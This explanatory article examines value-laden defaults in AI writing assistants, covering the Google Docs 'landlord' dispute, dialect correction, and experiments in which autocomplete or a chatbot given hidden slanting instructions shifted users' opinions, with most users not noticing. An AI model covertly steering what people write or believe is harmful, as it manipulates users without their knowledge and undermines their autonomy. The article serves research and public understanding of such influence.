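# Value-laden defaults in AI writing assistants, and how user overrides should count

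## What is a value-laden default in a writing assistant?

A writing assistant is software that suggests text or changes while a person writes. Depending on the product, it completes sentences, flags words or rewrites passages, and the user can accept or reject each suggestion. Word processors have checked spelling for decades. More recently, language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from large amounts of existing writing, have made it possible to suggest whole phrases and now whole documents.

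A writing assistant's default is what it suggests, if anything, when the user has expressed no preference. The default is value-laden when it favours one contested view, norm or style over another, as can happen when a suggestion involves a judgement about tone, politics or proper language. Researchers have asked whether such defaults change what people write and believe. Designers must also decide what the software should do when a user keeps refusing them.

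### Completions, flags and rewrites

Inline completion shows the writer a likely way to finish a sentence. In Gmail's version, Smart Compose, the writer presses Tab to accept the suggestion. The feature is on unless the user turns it off, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that with each keystroke, Gmail sends the text so far to a model, along with context such as the subject line, the previous email and the date. The model extends several candidate phrases a word at a time and keeps the most probable ones. Gmail displays only the top candidate, and only if its probability (adjusted for length) is above a threshold. The default is therefore one phrase out of very many, and the writer never sees the others.

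Flags underline a word or phrase the user has already typed and usually suggest a replacement. This requires choosing which words to mark and what to offer instead, and any word left unmarked is treated as acceptable.

In rewriting, the user submits a passage and gets back a new version. Google (2026) has added a "Match writing style" tool to its Gemini assistant for Docs. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) notes that LinkedIn offered to improve users' posts for more than two years before withdrawing the feature. A request such as "make this clearer" leaves the assistant to decide word choice, emphasis, warmth and how firmly to state each claim. The default covers all of these together, so a user who likes the new punctuation may also get a new tone.

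### Where correction stops

As a rough test, a writing assistant's default is value-laden if a competent writer who understood the suggestion could still refuse it on grounds of meaning or principle. For example, a writer could refuse to change "landlord" to "property owner" because a landlord lets property to tenants, while a property owner may live in it alone. The change removes the implied tenant, whom the writer may have good reason to keep. Changing "teh" to "the" is not value-laden, because nobody means to write "teh".

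By that test, replacing "policemen" with "police officers" is value-laden too, even though many people think "police officers" is the better term. A value-laden choice is contestable, but it can still be right. Some choices are also more value-laden than others. The Oxford comma ranks low because, although stylists argue about it, the choice matters little.

Dialect is harder to classify. African American English has its own consistent grammar, and in the sentence "They be waking up too early," the word "be" shows that the event recurs (the example is from the annotation guide in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, 2024). An assistant that underlines "be" and offers "are" presents the change as a correction, but it removes the meaning that the event is habitual.

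*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six openly downloadable models favoured dialect or standard English when continuing dialect text. After the line "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across a corpus of more than 17,000 tweets, all six tended towards the standard continuation even after dialect text, and double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were among the strongest triggers. The paper tested the models themselves, so it is indirect evidence about any particular product.

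In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black American users of writing tools and watched them work. Participants described corrections of common names and expressions as hurtful, but many also valued help in sounding professional and were uncomfortable with software that tried to imitate their dialect. Although the sample is too small to show how common each reaction is, it does show that the same users may want standard English in a cover letter and resent it elsewhere. Correcting dialect by default and leaving it alone by default therefore both depend on an assumption about what the writer is trying to do. This makes marking a dialect form a value-laden default, like marking "landlord", even though the underline looks like the one under "teh".

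Deciding which options to put in a menu is also a value-laden choice. Users of the checker Grammarly can choose American, British, Canadian, Australian or Indian English, according to Grammarly's *Select between British English, American English, Canadian English, and Australian English*. These are all national varieties, and the list does not include African American English.

### The Google Docs dispute

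The "landlord" example comes from a real argument. In a 2021 preview, Google promised that Docs would recommend "chairperson" instead of "chairman" and "mail carrier" instead of "mailman". On 31 March, Google (2022) announced suggestions for inclusive language, active voice, conciseness and word choice, along with warnings about inappropriate words. All of these were on by default for eligible business and education customers, and users could disable them. Docs underlined the text in purple, and users could click it to see a short description and accept or reject the suggestion.

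Within weeks, journalists were collecting odd results. One of them, Rebecca Baird-Remba, tweeted that Docs had flagged "landlord" and offered "property owner" or "proprietor", as reported in Vice's *Google's AI-Powered 'Inclusive Warnings' Feature Is Very Broken* (2022). Vice's staff got a warning for typing "Motherboard", the name of their website. When they pasted in John F. Kennedy's inaugural address, Docs suggested replacing "for all mankind" with "for all humankind". Docs flagged nothing in an interview with the former Klan leader David Duke that was full of slurs.

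Google told Vice that the feature was in an "ongoing evolution". It said its models could reflect human biases because they learned from millions of common phrases, and that it might never have a complete solution. On 25 April a spokesperson told The Washington Times (2022) that Google had paused the inclusive-language suggestions for review because of concerns that they could "over or undercorrect certain phrases". By 20 May Google had added a note to its announcement saying that it had paused the rollout of the whole set of features, though users already in the test programme kept them. Google did not discuss "landlord" in any of the statements the press quoted.

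The coverage mixed two kinds of complaint. The feature failed by its own standard when it flagged "Motherboard" and failed to flag anything over Duke, and better software would fix those errors. The complaint about "landlord" would remain, because it is about which word is right. Critics also disagreed about which way that suggestion leaned. Vice, which supported "police officers" and similar changes, thought "property owner" flattered landlords, much as "person of means" flatters a billionaire. Chris Talgo of the right-leaning Heartland Institute, quoted in The Washington Times, saw Big Tech censorship.

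The economic-policy scholar Lazar Radic made the more careful objection in The Telegraph's *Big Brother (sorry, Big Person) is correcting you on Google* (2022). He called the feature a nudge, which presumes that the nudger knows better than the user, and asked what happens when "landlord" is the better word for a novel. Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education, responded to the charge of censorship in The Washington Times. He had no problem with suggestions but thought the trouble would start when institutions required them. That seems right about censorship, but it leaves open which suggestions should be on by default.

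Gizmodo found that Microsoft Word's inclusiveness checks were off by default and that users could enable them category by category. Having the checks off is also a default. It spares writers who dislike such advice, but writers who would welcome it have to find the setting.

### Gmail's missing pronouns

Withholding a suggestion can also be a value-laden default. *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'*, a Reuters report carried by Global News, describes how a Google research scientist typed "I am meeting an investor next week" in January 2018, before Smart Compose launched, and the software suggested "Do you want to meet him?" The team of about 15 tried several workarounds but found none that was both unbiased and worthwhile, so it stopped the feature from suggesting gendered pronouns at all. Product manager Paul Lambert said the ban affected fewer than 1 percent of the cases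 in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion.

No neutral completion was available here. Suggesting "him" would repeat the imbalance in the data, suggesting "her" would often be wrong, and suggesting "them" would take a side in a separate argument about pronouns. Google chose to suggest nothing because it judged that a few extra keystrokes for the writer mattered less than the offence of a wrong guess. This is a value judgement about which harm matters more, though an easy one to defend.

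When an assistant withholds a suggestion, the user also has nothing to reject. The policy was in place when Smart Compose launched in May 2018, according to Mashable's *Google got rid of Smart Compose pronouns because humans are sexist*, and the public learned of it from interviews that November. The same Global News article reports that Google had also barred its predictive tools from suggesting slurs or mentions of tragic events and its business rivals. The ban on mentioning rivals protects Google more obviously than it protects the writer, who has no way to notice it.

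### Where the norms come from

These defaults come partly from the training text. Chen and colleagues trained Smart Compose on user-written emails from a collection of about 8 billion English messages, and the training rewards the model for giving high probability to the words people actually wrote next. If people mostly write "him" in emails about investors, the model will learn to predict "him". The confidence threshold probably adds to this, because it lets through only the phrases to which the model gives the highest probability. In *Smart Compose*, an announcement from Google's research team, Wu (2018) describes such associations as deeply entangled in language data.

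Word frequency cannot explain the flags in Google Docs, though. "Mankind" is a common word, so a model that only predicted common text would be unlikely to flag it. Somebody must have added a norm, but Google does not explain how in its quoted statements.

Tuning on human ratings is one way a default can take on annotators' taste. Annotators see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on matched texts in African American and mainstream English. The models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting the human choice for the dialect versions, and all 17 scored the mainstream versions higher. Those dialect texts were machine translations. On pairs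 where people had written both versions, 11 of the 17 models gave the dialect text equal or slightly higher scores, so some of the gap may reflect clumsy translation. However, the researchers had to score the human-written texts without any prompt, which weakens that comparison.

Vendors also write rules by hand. According to Microsoft's *New AI tools help writers be more clear, concise and inclusive*, the company employs native speakers and linguists in 20 languages to draft the rules for grammar, clarity and conciseness, and to advise which inclusiveness critiques would be unwelcome in a given market. Employers can add their own settings. For example, Grammarly lets a team's administrator set a type of stylistic suggestion to "On for all" or "Off for all".

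With the newest assistants, a developer can change the norms by typing a sentence into the system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's text and is usually hidden from the user. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the model Grok to add context to people's posts. On abortion, Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced the difference to a single guideline that X had supplied. The feature does not edit posts, but the researchers also added ideological statements to the system prompts of models that were editing text, and the slant of the edits shifted in the expected directions.

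### Why the judgement is easy to miss

A suggestion has low salience when it is easy to miss as an influence because it looks like help with wording. Much of this is due to placement. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) describe inline text at the cursor as the most common way AI suggestions enter writing today. The text appears where the writer is already looking. Google's engineers aimed to show it within 60 milliseconds in 90% of cases, well under the 100 milliseconds at which people begin to notice a delay. Accepting it takes one keystroke, which is less effort than typing an alternative. Bhat and colleagues also point out that even an assistant meant to be neutral must choose which framings and arguments to present.

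Value-laden suggestions also appear alongside ordinary corrections. Docs used the same purple underline for wordy phrases and for "landlord", and Google's spokesperson compared the feature to "a thesaurus or spell checker", and people are used to obeying spell checkers. Even so, the inclusive-language warnings were fairly conspicuous because their label referred to a social norm, which is probably why they caused a row. Docs also suggested that a Vice writer replace "annoyed" with "angry" or "upset" to make the writing "flow better". That changes which emotion the sentence reports, but the suggestion included no warning about values.

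### Ways of overriding a suggestion

An override is any act that replaces the assistant's choice with the user's. Existing products allow roughly seven kinds, listed here from the weakest statement of preference to the strongest.

1. **Typing past.** The user ignores a completion and carries on writing.
2. **Closing.** The user rejects the one suggestion on the screen, for instance with Grammarly's "Dismiss" button.
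3. **Undoing.** The user reverses a change that the software has already made, such as an automatic correction.
4. **Editing.** The user takes the suggestion and then reworks it, say by accepting "property owner" and changing it to "landlady".
5. **"Do not suggest again".** The user refuses a whole type of suggestion from now on. Grammarly's label for this has been "Turn off suggestions like this" and, in its newer agent, which Grammarly describes on a separate help page, "Hide suggestions like this".
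6. **Switching off.** The user disables a category of advice or the entire feature. Microsoft's *Grammar settings* explains how to clear individual checks in Word, and also that "Reset All" brings the defaults back.
7. **Written instruction.** The user states the preference in words, for example by telling a rewriting tool to keep "landlord" throughout.

Typing past and closing are silent dismissals because they give no reason. The last three are explicit overrides because they state a preference meant to last. Undoing and editing fall in between, and products sometimes treat them in unexpected ways. Google's help page says that clicking "Undo" on an automatic correction in Docs turns that correction off permanently, so a user who meant to fix one word may have set a rule. An action can also apply more widely than the user expects. Lafayette College's *Disabling Gemini smart features in Google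 Workspace* warns that hiding the Gemini bar in one Google document hides it in all the others.

The stronger overrides are also less widely available. Grammarly offers "Turn off suggestions like this" only for some issues, including Oxford commas, filler words and the passive voice. In its announcement of the 2022 Docs flags, Google said writers could accept a suggestion, reject it, or disable the feature, but it mentioned no way to keep the advice about "policemen" while turning off the advice about "landlord".

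## Do biased suggestions change what people think, even when they are rejected?

A writer who rejects a suggestion by typing past it has usually read it first. Researchers have tested whether reading suggestions affects what writers think by measuring attitude shift, the difference between the opinion a person reports after writing and either their own earlier answer or the opinions of people who wrote without help.

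### An assistant with a view on social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers showed 1,506 adults in the United States a mock-up of a Reddit discussion and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, 508 had a writing assistant whose suggestions supported the view that social media is good, and 491 had one whose suggestions supported the view that it is bad. When a participant paused, a suggested continuation began to appear about a second and a half later, and the participant could accept it one word at a time by pressing Tab.

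The suggestions came from OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the researchers slanted by placing a hidden instruction before the participant's text. In early trials this was too weak, because when people argued firmly for the other side, the model's continuations supported that side too. The researchers added another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both in place, raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side. The assistant thus kept suggesting the same side to people who disagreed with it, whereas an ordinary completion model would probably have shifted towards their view.

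Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence of the essays. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains part of this, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds. The effect was about half as large, though still clear, among those who took four to six minutes.

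The participants' opinions moved less than their essays did. In a survey after the task, 35% of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. That difference is 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). The critical assistant moved opinion by 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Both effects are small by the usual conventions in psychology.

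The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because they worried that participants would feel bound by their earlier answers. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, but the assistant had influenced those answers too. The groups can still be validly compared because participants were randomly assigned, but the experiment cannot show how much any one person's opinion changed.

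### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, the follow-up to the 2023 paper, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, led the study, and four of the five co-authors had also worked on the 2023 paper. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in all (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

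In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group had no help. Another had autocomplete from the model GPT-3.5, with suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing. A third group read a fixed list of the model's arguments, then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the purpose harder to guess.

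People who had the slanted autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the control group, on a five-point scale. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, 1 meant "no", 3 meant "not sure" and 5 meant "yes". If half the people moved one step, the average would shift by half a point. Autocomplete also moved people more than the fixed list of the same arguments did, so the information in the suggestions cannot account for the whole effect.

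The second experiment filled the main gap in the 2023 design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who saw such suggestions shifted from their earlier answers towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not shift.

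Few people noticed the bias. About three-quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan reports that most of them completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. In the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that 10% of people whose own view matched the assistant's noticed an imbalance, compared with 30% of people on the other side. More than half of those on the other side still agreed that the suggestions were balanced.

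### The people who accepted nothing

Roughly 30% of the participants with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too, and quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough even if people resist using them". If that is right, a company that measured its influence by counting accepted suggestions would underestimate it, because it would record no influence on these participants.

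However, this finding is less secure than the average shift. Random assignment makes the whole autocomplete group comparable with the whole control group, but it does not make the 30% who accepted no suggestions comparable with the controls, because their own responses to the assistant put them in that subgroup. The right comparison would be with control group members who would also have accepted nothing, but nobody can identify them.

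The average isn't enough to tell either. An average shift of 0.45 points, for example, could mean that everybody moved by 0.45, or that the 70% who accepted something moved by about 0.64 and the rest did not move at all.

Looking only at people who accepted nothing may make the effect seem smaller than it is. In the 2023 experiment, where about a quarter of participants accepted nothing, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions than people who agreed. If the same was true of the essays on testing, those who accepted nothing were more opposed to testing than average to begin with. Comparing them with all the controls would then understate how far their views had moved.

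But people also refuse suggestions for other reasons. A confident supporter of testing who already has several arguments in mind has little use for autocomplete. If enough such people were among the 30%, the group would look persuaded even though it had agreed with the assistant from the start. A fast typist who barely reads the suggestions might also accept none, and any apparent shift in that person's views would need another explanation.

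Measuring people's opinions before they write helps with this problem. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that the shift among people who used none of the suggested text held across all the topics, which would include the four on which the researchers had measured opinions in advance. Subtracting each person's earlier answer from their later one removes any steady difference between people who accept nothing and everyone else, but not differences in how their opinions would have changed anyway. For example, people who refuse help may also think harder about the question while writing.

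A cleaner test would show the suggestions to a randomly chosen group with the Tab key disabled, so that nobody could accept any and participants would not select themselves into the group that accepted none. The fixed list in the testing experiment comes fairly close, since its readers had no suggestions to accept, and it had a weaker effect than autocomplete. But they read the list before they started, whereas autocomplete shows the writer an argument mid-sentence. The claim that rejected suggestions shift opinion is therefore plausible, and the most likely bias would make the effect look smaller, but the claim still needs an experiment designed to test it.

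### From having ideas to judging them

Bhat and colleagues studied what writers do while suggestions are appearing, which may help explain how a refused suggestion could have an effect. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant and interviewed them immediately afterwards. Each participant watched a replay of their session, which the interviewer paused at key moments to ask what they had been thinking.

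In standard accounts of writing, the writer recalls experiences and facts, then puts them into words. The interviewees began that way too, but suggestions often arrived while they were still planning a sentence. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Their task had changed from working out what they thought to deciding whether they agreed, which takes less effort. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

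Participants did not need to agree strongly with a suggestion to accept it. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Two others came to trust the assistant enough to press Tab before reading the whole sentence. Most felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. A list of true but one-sided points can bias an essay even if the writer stands by every sentence.

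Writers rejected suggestions for reasons such as disagreement or a wish to keep their own voice, but some then wrote about the same point anyway. One participant, who was much more critical of social media than the assistant's suggestions were, wanted to argue against the one it had just made. Another rejected a suggestion and then wanted to write their own version of the idea. In such cases the suggestion had set the topic, even though the writer chose the words and sometimes took the opposite side.

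The team also reanalysed 1,291 logged sessions from the 2023 experiment, 829 of which involved an assistant, and found that suggestions took up a good deal of attention. Participants with an assistant accepted about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds in an average session. The researchers estimated from the control group's pauses that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds if the assistant had not changed how people wrote. Participants probably spent the remaining 40 seconds or so reading and judging the suggestions.

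To trace ideas, the researchers used a language model to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or contact with friends and family. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic almost quadrupled the odds that a writer would cover it. When the researchers counted only the words that writers typed themselves, seeing a suggestion multiplied the odds by 1.65. If 20% of people would have raised a topic anyway, that increase would bring the share to about 29%.

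These figures do not isolate the effect of rejected suggestions, because the typed words include those of people who accepted a sentence about loneliness and then added their own example. The direction of influence is also uncertain. Autocomplete continues what is already on the page, so a writer who has begun on bullying will tend to see suggestions about bullying. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is less open to this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and the assistant's slant must have caused the difference, but this comparison includes text they accepted. The interviews come closest to showing that a refused suggestion can steer an essay, but they rely on 19 people's explanations of their own behaviour.

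### Why would an opinion follow?

A suggestion can change what participants write about without persuading them. A participant who writes an angry reply to a suggestion may end up more opposed to it than before. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism behind the shift, and listed three candidates.

One explanation is cognitive dissonance. In Leon Festinger's original theory, as *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* summarises it, people feel discomfort when related thoughts conflict, which motivates them to remove the conflict. Someone who dislikes standardised tests and has just written in praise of them can reduce the discomfort by disliking them less. *Motivated explanation* notes that, for this to happen, people must attribute the discomfort to something they freely did, not to an outside cause.

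Self-perception theory holds that people sometimes work out their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they have done, without needing to feel any discomfort. Someone might think, "I wrote that tests are fair, so I suppose I think so." *An Attitude Strength and Self-Perception Framework* gives two conditions for this. The person's existing attitude must be weak or unclear, and the behaviour must have been voluntary.

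The remaining candidate is biased scanning, in which writing with a slanted assistant brings one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are still the easiest to recall when writers give their opinions in the survey. The theories therefore predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Who should shift most | What should weaken the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Dissonance | People who wrote against a view they hold firmly | Something else to blame for the discomfort |
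| Self-perception | People with weak or unclear views | A sense that the words were not a free choice |
| Biased scanning | People who spent longest on one side's arguments | Thinking through the other side before answering |

People who accepted no suggestions would be especially useful for telling these theories apart. Dissonance and self-perception both start from what the person wrote. Someone who refused every suggestion and wrote an honest essay against testing has no conflict to resolve, and would infer from the essay that they oppose testing. Biased scanning fits this case better, because a person has to think about an argument, at least briefly, to reject it. The other two theories could still apply if the suggestions had tilted the essay indirectly, by changing its topics. A researcher could check this by having judges rate the essays of people who saw suggestions with the Tab key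 disabled. If those essays leaned no further towards the assistant's position than the control essays did, but the writers' opinions still shifted, the shift would be hard to explain by dissonance or self-perception.

A replication of a classic essay-writing experiment also gives some reason to doubt dissonance. According to *When replication fails* (2024), a commentary by the replication team, the theory predicts that people who write against their own view will change their attitude more if they feel they had a choice. The team tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference between high and low choice. However, people who wrote against their view did report different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, so writing the essay seems to matter even if feeling free to choose may not. The result also casts some doubt on self-perception theory,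 which requires free choice too, although the same pattern would appear if the experiment failed to change how free participants felt. Similarly, a warning about the assistant's bias should give people an outside cause to blame, yet warnings did not reduce the shift in the four-topic experiment.

The suggestions may also have persuaded people in more ordinary ways, such as by containing good arguments. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this explained the whole effect, because the slant appeared from the first sentence of the essays and did not grow, as they would expect if arguments were gradually convincing people. This is weak evidence, since a suggestion shown at the writer's first pause could already contain a good argument. The 2026 experiment provides better evidence, because people who read the arguments in a fixed list changed their views less than people who received suggestions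 while writing.

Another possible explanation is that people defer to the assistant. Even among people whose view the assistant contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise, and several interviewees took its polished sentences as a sign that it knew the subject. Yet participants' comments in the 2023 experiment gave little sign that they felt obliged to follow the suggestions.

An experimenter could distinguish some of these accounts fairly easily. Measuring how firmly people hold their views beforehand would help distinguish dissonance from self-perception, since the two theories predict the largest shifts in opposite groups. To test biased scanning, the experimenter could ask a random half of the participants to list arguments for the other side just before the survey.

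### How far the experiments reach

In all of this work the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to test what such a system could do. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much current assistants shift opinion. A 24-word argument about the Eighth Amendment, for example, would seldom pass the confidence threshold in Gmail's Smart Compose. The results are more relevant to what would happen if a developer added an instruction to favour one side.

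The experiments also assigned people a topic and paid them to write about it. In the 2023 study, the task took about six minutes and paid $1.50, and the essay had no consequences for the writer. Someone writing to a newspaper under their own name has more reason to read suggestions critically. The participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and six in ten described themselves as leaning liberal. The researchers also thought people were less likely to have entrenched views on the topic. That made it a good topic for detecting an effect, but the size of that effect is a poor guide to how large it would be on abortion.

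Participants gave their final opinions in the same session as the writing, and Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or whether repeated exposure adds to it. Mor Naaman, a senior member of the team, told Science News that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". A writing assistant could do that only if enough people used it to write about the relevant issue and the change in their opinions lasted until they voted.

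### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion over a longer period, though with a chatbot instead of a writing assistant. They built a general-purpose chatbot and let 3,160 registered voters get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

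The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated the answers as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, they estimated the covert effect at 1 percentage point and the open effect at 21.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and did so in about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. When the subject came up, the relevant sentences totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Rarity only partly explains the small effect, since the estimated effect among people who encountered the argument was still just 0.068 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier conversations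 had offered more openings encountered the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to the work on autocomplete. During the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably to some participants, and it gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the 0.22 that the favourable writing assistant produced on the same subject in 2023. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.101. So a hidden slant can shift opinion, and part of the shift can last, when something ensures that people spend time on the topic.

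The autocomplete experiments ensured this by assigning the essay, which is probably the main reason their effects look so much larger than the eight-week result. On a five-point scale, the open conversation about basic income moved people by 0.49 points and the covert campaign by 0.05. The slanted autocomplete moved people by nearly half a point, about as much as the open conversation, but the comparison is rough because the questions differed.

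The delay between exposure and survey may also affect the result. Among participants who had a chance to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, almost three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal, because people's behavior during the experiment determined who was in the group. The same problem affects the comparison between people who accepted no suggestions and the controls.

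A writing assistant has some advantages over a chatbot as a means of covert influence. Its suggestions appear when the user is already writing about fracking, so it does not need to steer the conversation there. The user also puts the result in their own words, or at least under their own name. Participants with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary one, and were less willing to keep using it. By contrast, most people with slanted autocomplete thought it was balanced.

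But an assistant can slant what someone writes about a political subject only when the subject comes up. On the chatbot platform, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, and most emails are probably no more political. A slanted writing assistant would therefore have the most opportunities with people who often write about public issues, such as journalists, campaigners and students writing essays. Many of them will already have firm views, which are usually harder to change. Students may be the exception, since an assigned essay is often the first time they have had to take a position on the subject.

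## Do suggestions change people's choice of words?

A writing assistant's suggestions can affect the wording of emails and reviews, even though most of these contain no political argument for it to slant. Research on this began several years before the opinion experiments, with studies of phone keyboards that predict the next few words.

### Early experiments with predictive text

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, first checked whether an ordinary text predictor favoured positive or negative phrases. Online reviews are mostly favourable, so they trained theirs on equal numbers of restaurant reviews at each star rating. Its suggestions were still more positive than what reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, raters judged the suggestion more positive than the reviewer's own words in 164 of 263 comparisons.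 The researchers had no firm explanation, but noted that even one-star reviews contain phrases such as "a friend recommended this to me". Balancing the training data by star rating therefore did not make the default neutral.

They then asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their phones, two with suggestions skewed positive and two with suggestions skewed negative. The instructions called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would not take them as hints about what to write. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones. This difference was about three-quarters as large as the effect of the writer giving the restaurant one more star.

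The amount of negative content did not differ significantly between the two sets of reviews, possibly because even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average. Everyone in the experiment received suggestions, so neither set can be compared with unaided writing.

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) compared writing with and without suggestions in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*. Each of 109 people wrote captions for 12 photographs. For four captions the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed none, and for four it showed them only when the model's confidence was high. The researchers called a word predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They ran the model over the finished text, so they could also apply this test to captions written without suggestions.

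Captions written without suggestions averaged 14.6 words, 6.7 of them unpredictable. With suggestions always visible, captions averaged 13.9 words, 5.6 of them unpredictable. When the system hid low-confidence suggestions, as Gmail's Smart Compose does, captions still averaged only 13.4 words, 5.8 of them unpredictable.

The researchers proposed two reasons. A writer about to type "green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested and skip the colour, and one thinking of "hitter" may accept "man" instead. Saving effort cannot be the whole explanation, because the captions that took the most typing were also the longest. Suggestions also had benefits, since 73 of the 124 captions with typing errors came from the third written without them, and participants much preferred having them. The model had learned from captions of similar photographs, so its suggestions probably fitted the task better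 than an ordinary phone keyboard's would.

Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, watched 14 people in India write film reviews. All were students or recent graduates whose first language was not English but who had gone to school in English. Each reviewed one film without help, then another with suggestions from a model trained on either positive or negative reviews. They thought aloud as they wrote and explained their choices afterwards.

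The suggestions affected some writers whose opinion was fairly close to the model's. One had rated a film 8 out of 10 but began by complaining about its pace. After seeing favourable suggestions, the writer decided they were being "too much of a downer" and praised the plot. Another gave a film 5 out of 10, received hostile suggestions, and said the review would have been more positive without them. Others resisted, including one who softened "the movie is just boring" to "the movie did get boring to watch". When the model's opinion was far from their own, most writers dismissed the suggestions with some irritation. One reacted to repeated favourable suggestions by changing "okay-ish" to "not good".

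Participants adopted the model's stock phrases more readily than its sentiment. Two people reviewing different films both wrote that the acting was "top-notch", and several replaced detailed sentences with short ones about the acting or the story. Participants often gave up their own phrasing for the model's, but the researchers never saw anyone abandon an idea they had already formed. Everyone wrote the unaided review first and reviewed a different film with the model's help, so tiredness or the change of film could explain some of the difference in style.

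### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

In these experiments the model had learned from the kind of text participants were writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) instead tested a general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on two groups with different writing habits. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in one country all their lives, and randomly gave some of each group autocomplete from the model. Participants wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave.

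The researchers did not tell the model to favour either culture, but the first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, but each could be up to ten words long, so accepted text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

To compare essays, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without autocomplete and 0.54 with it. That score does not show which group's writing changed, so they also compared each group's assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones. Autocomplete made Indian essays more similar to unaided American ones by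 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays more similar to unaided Indian ones by 0.12.

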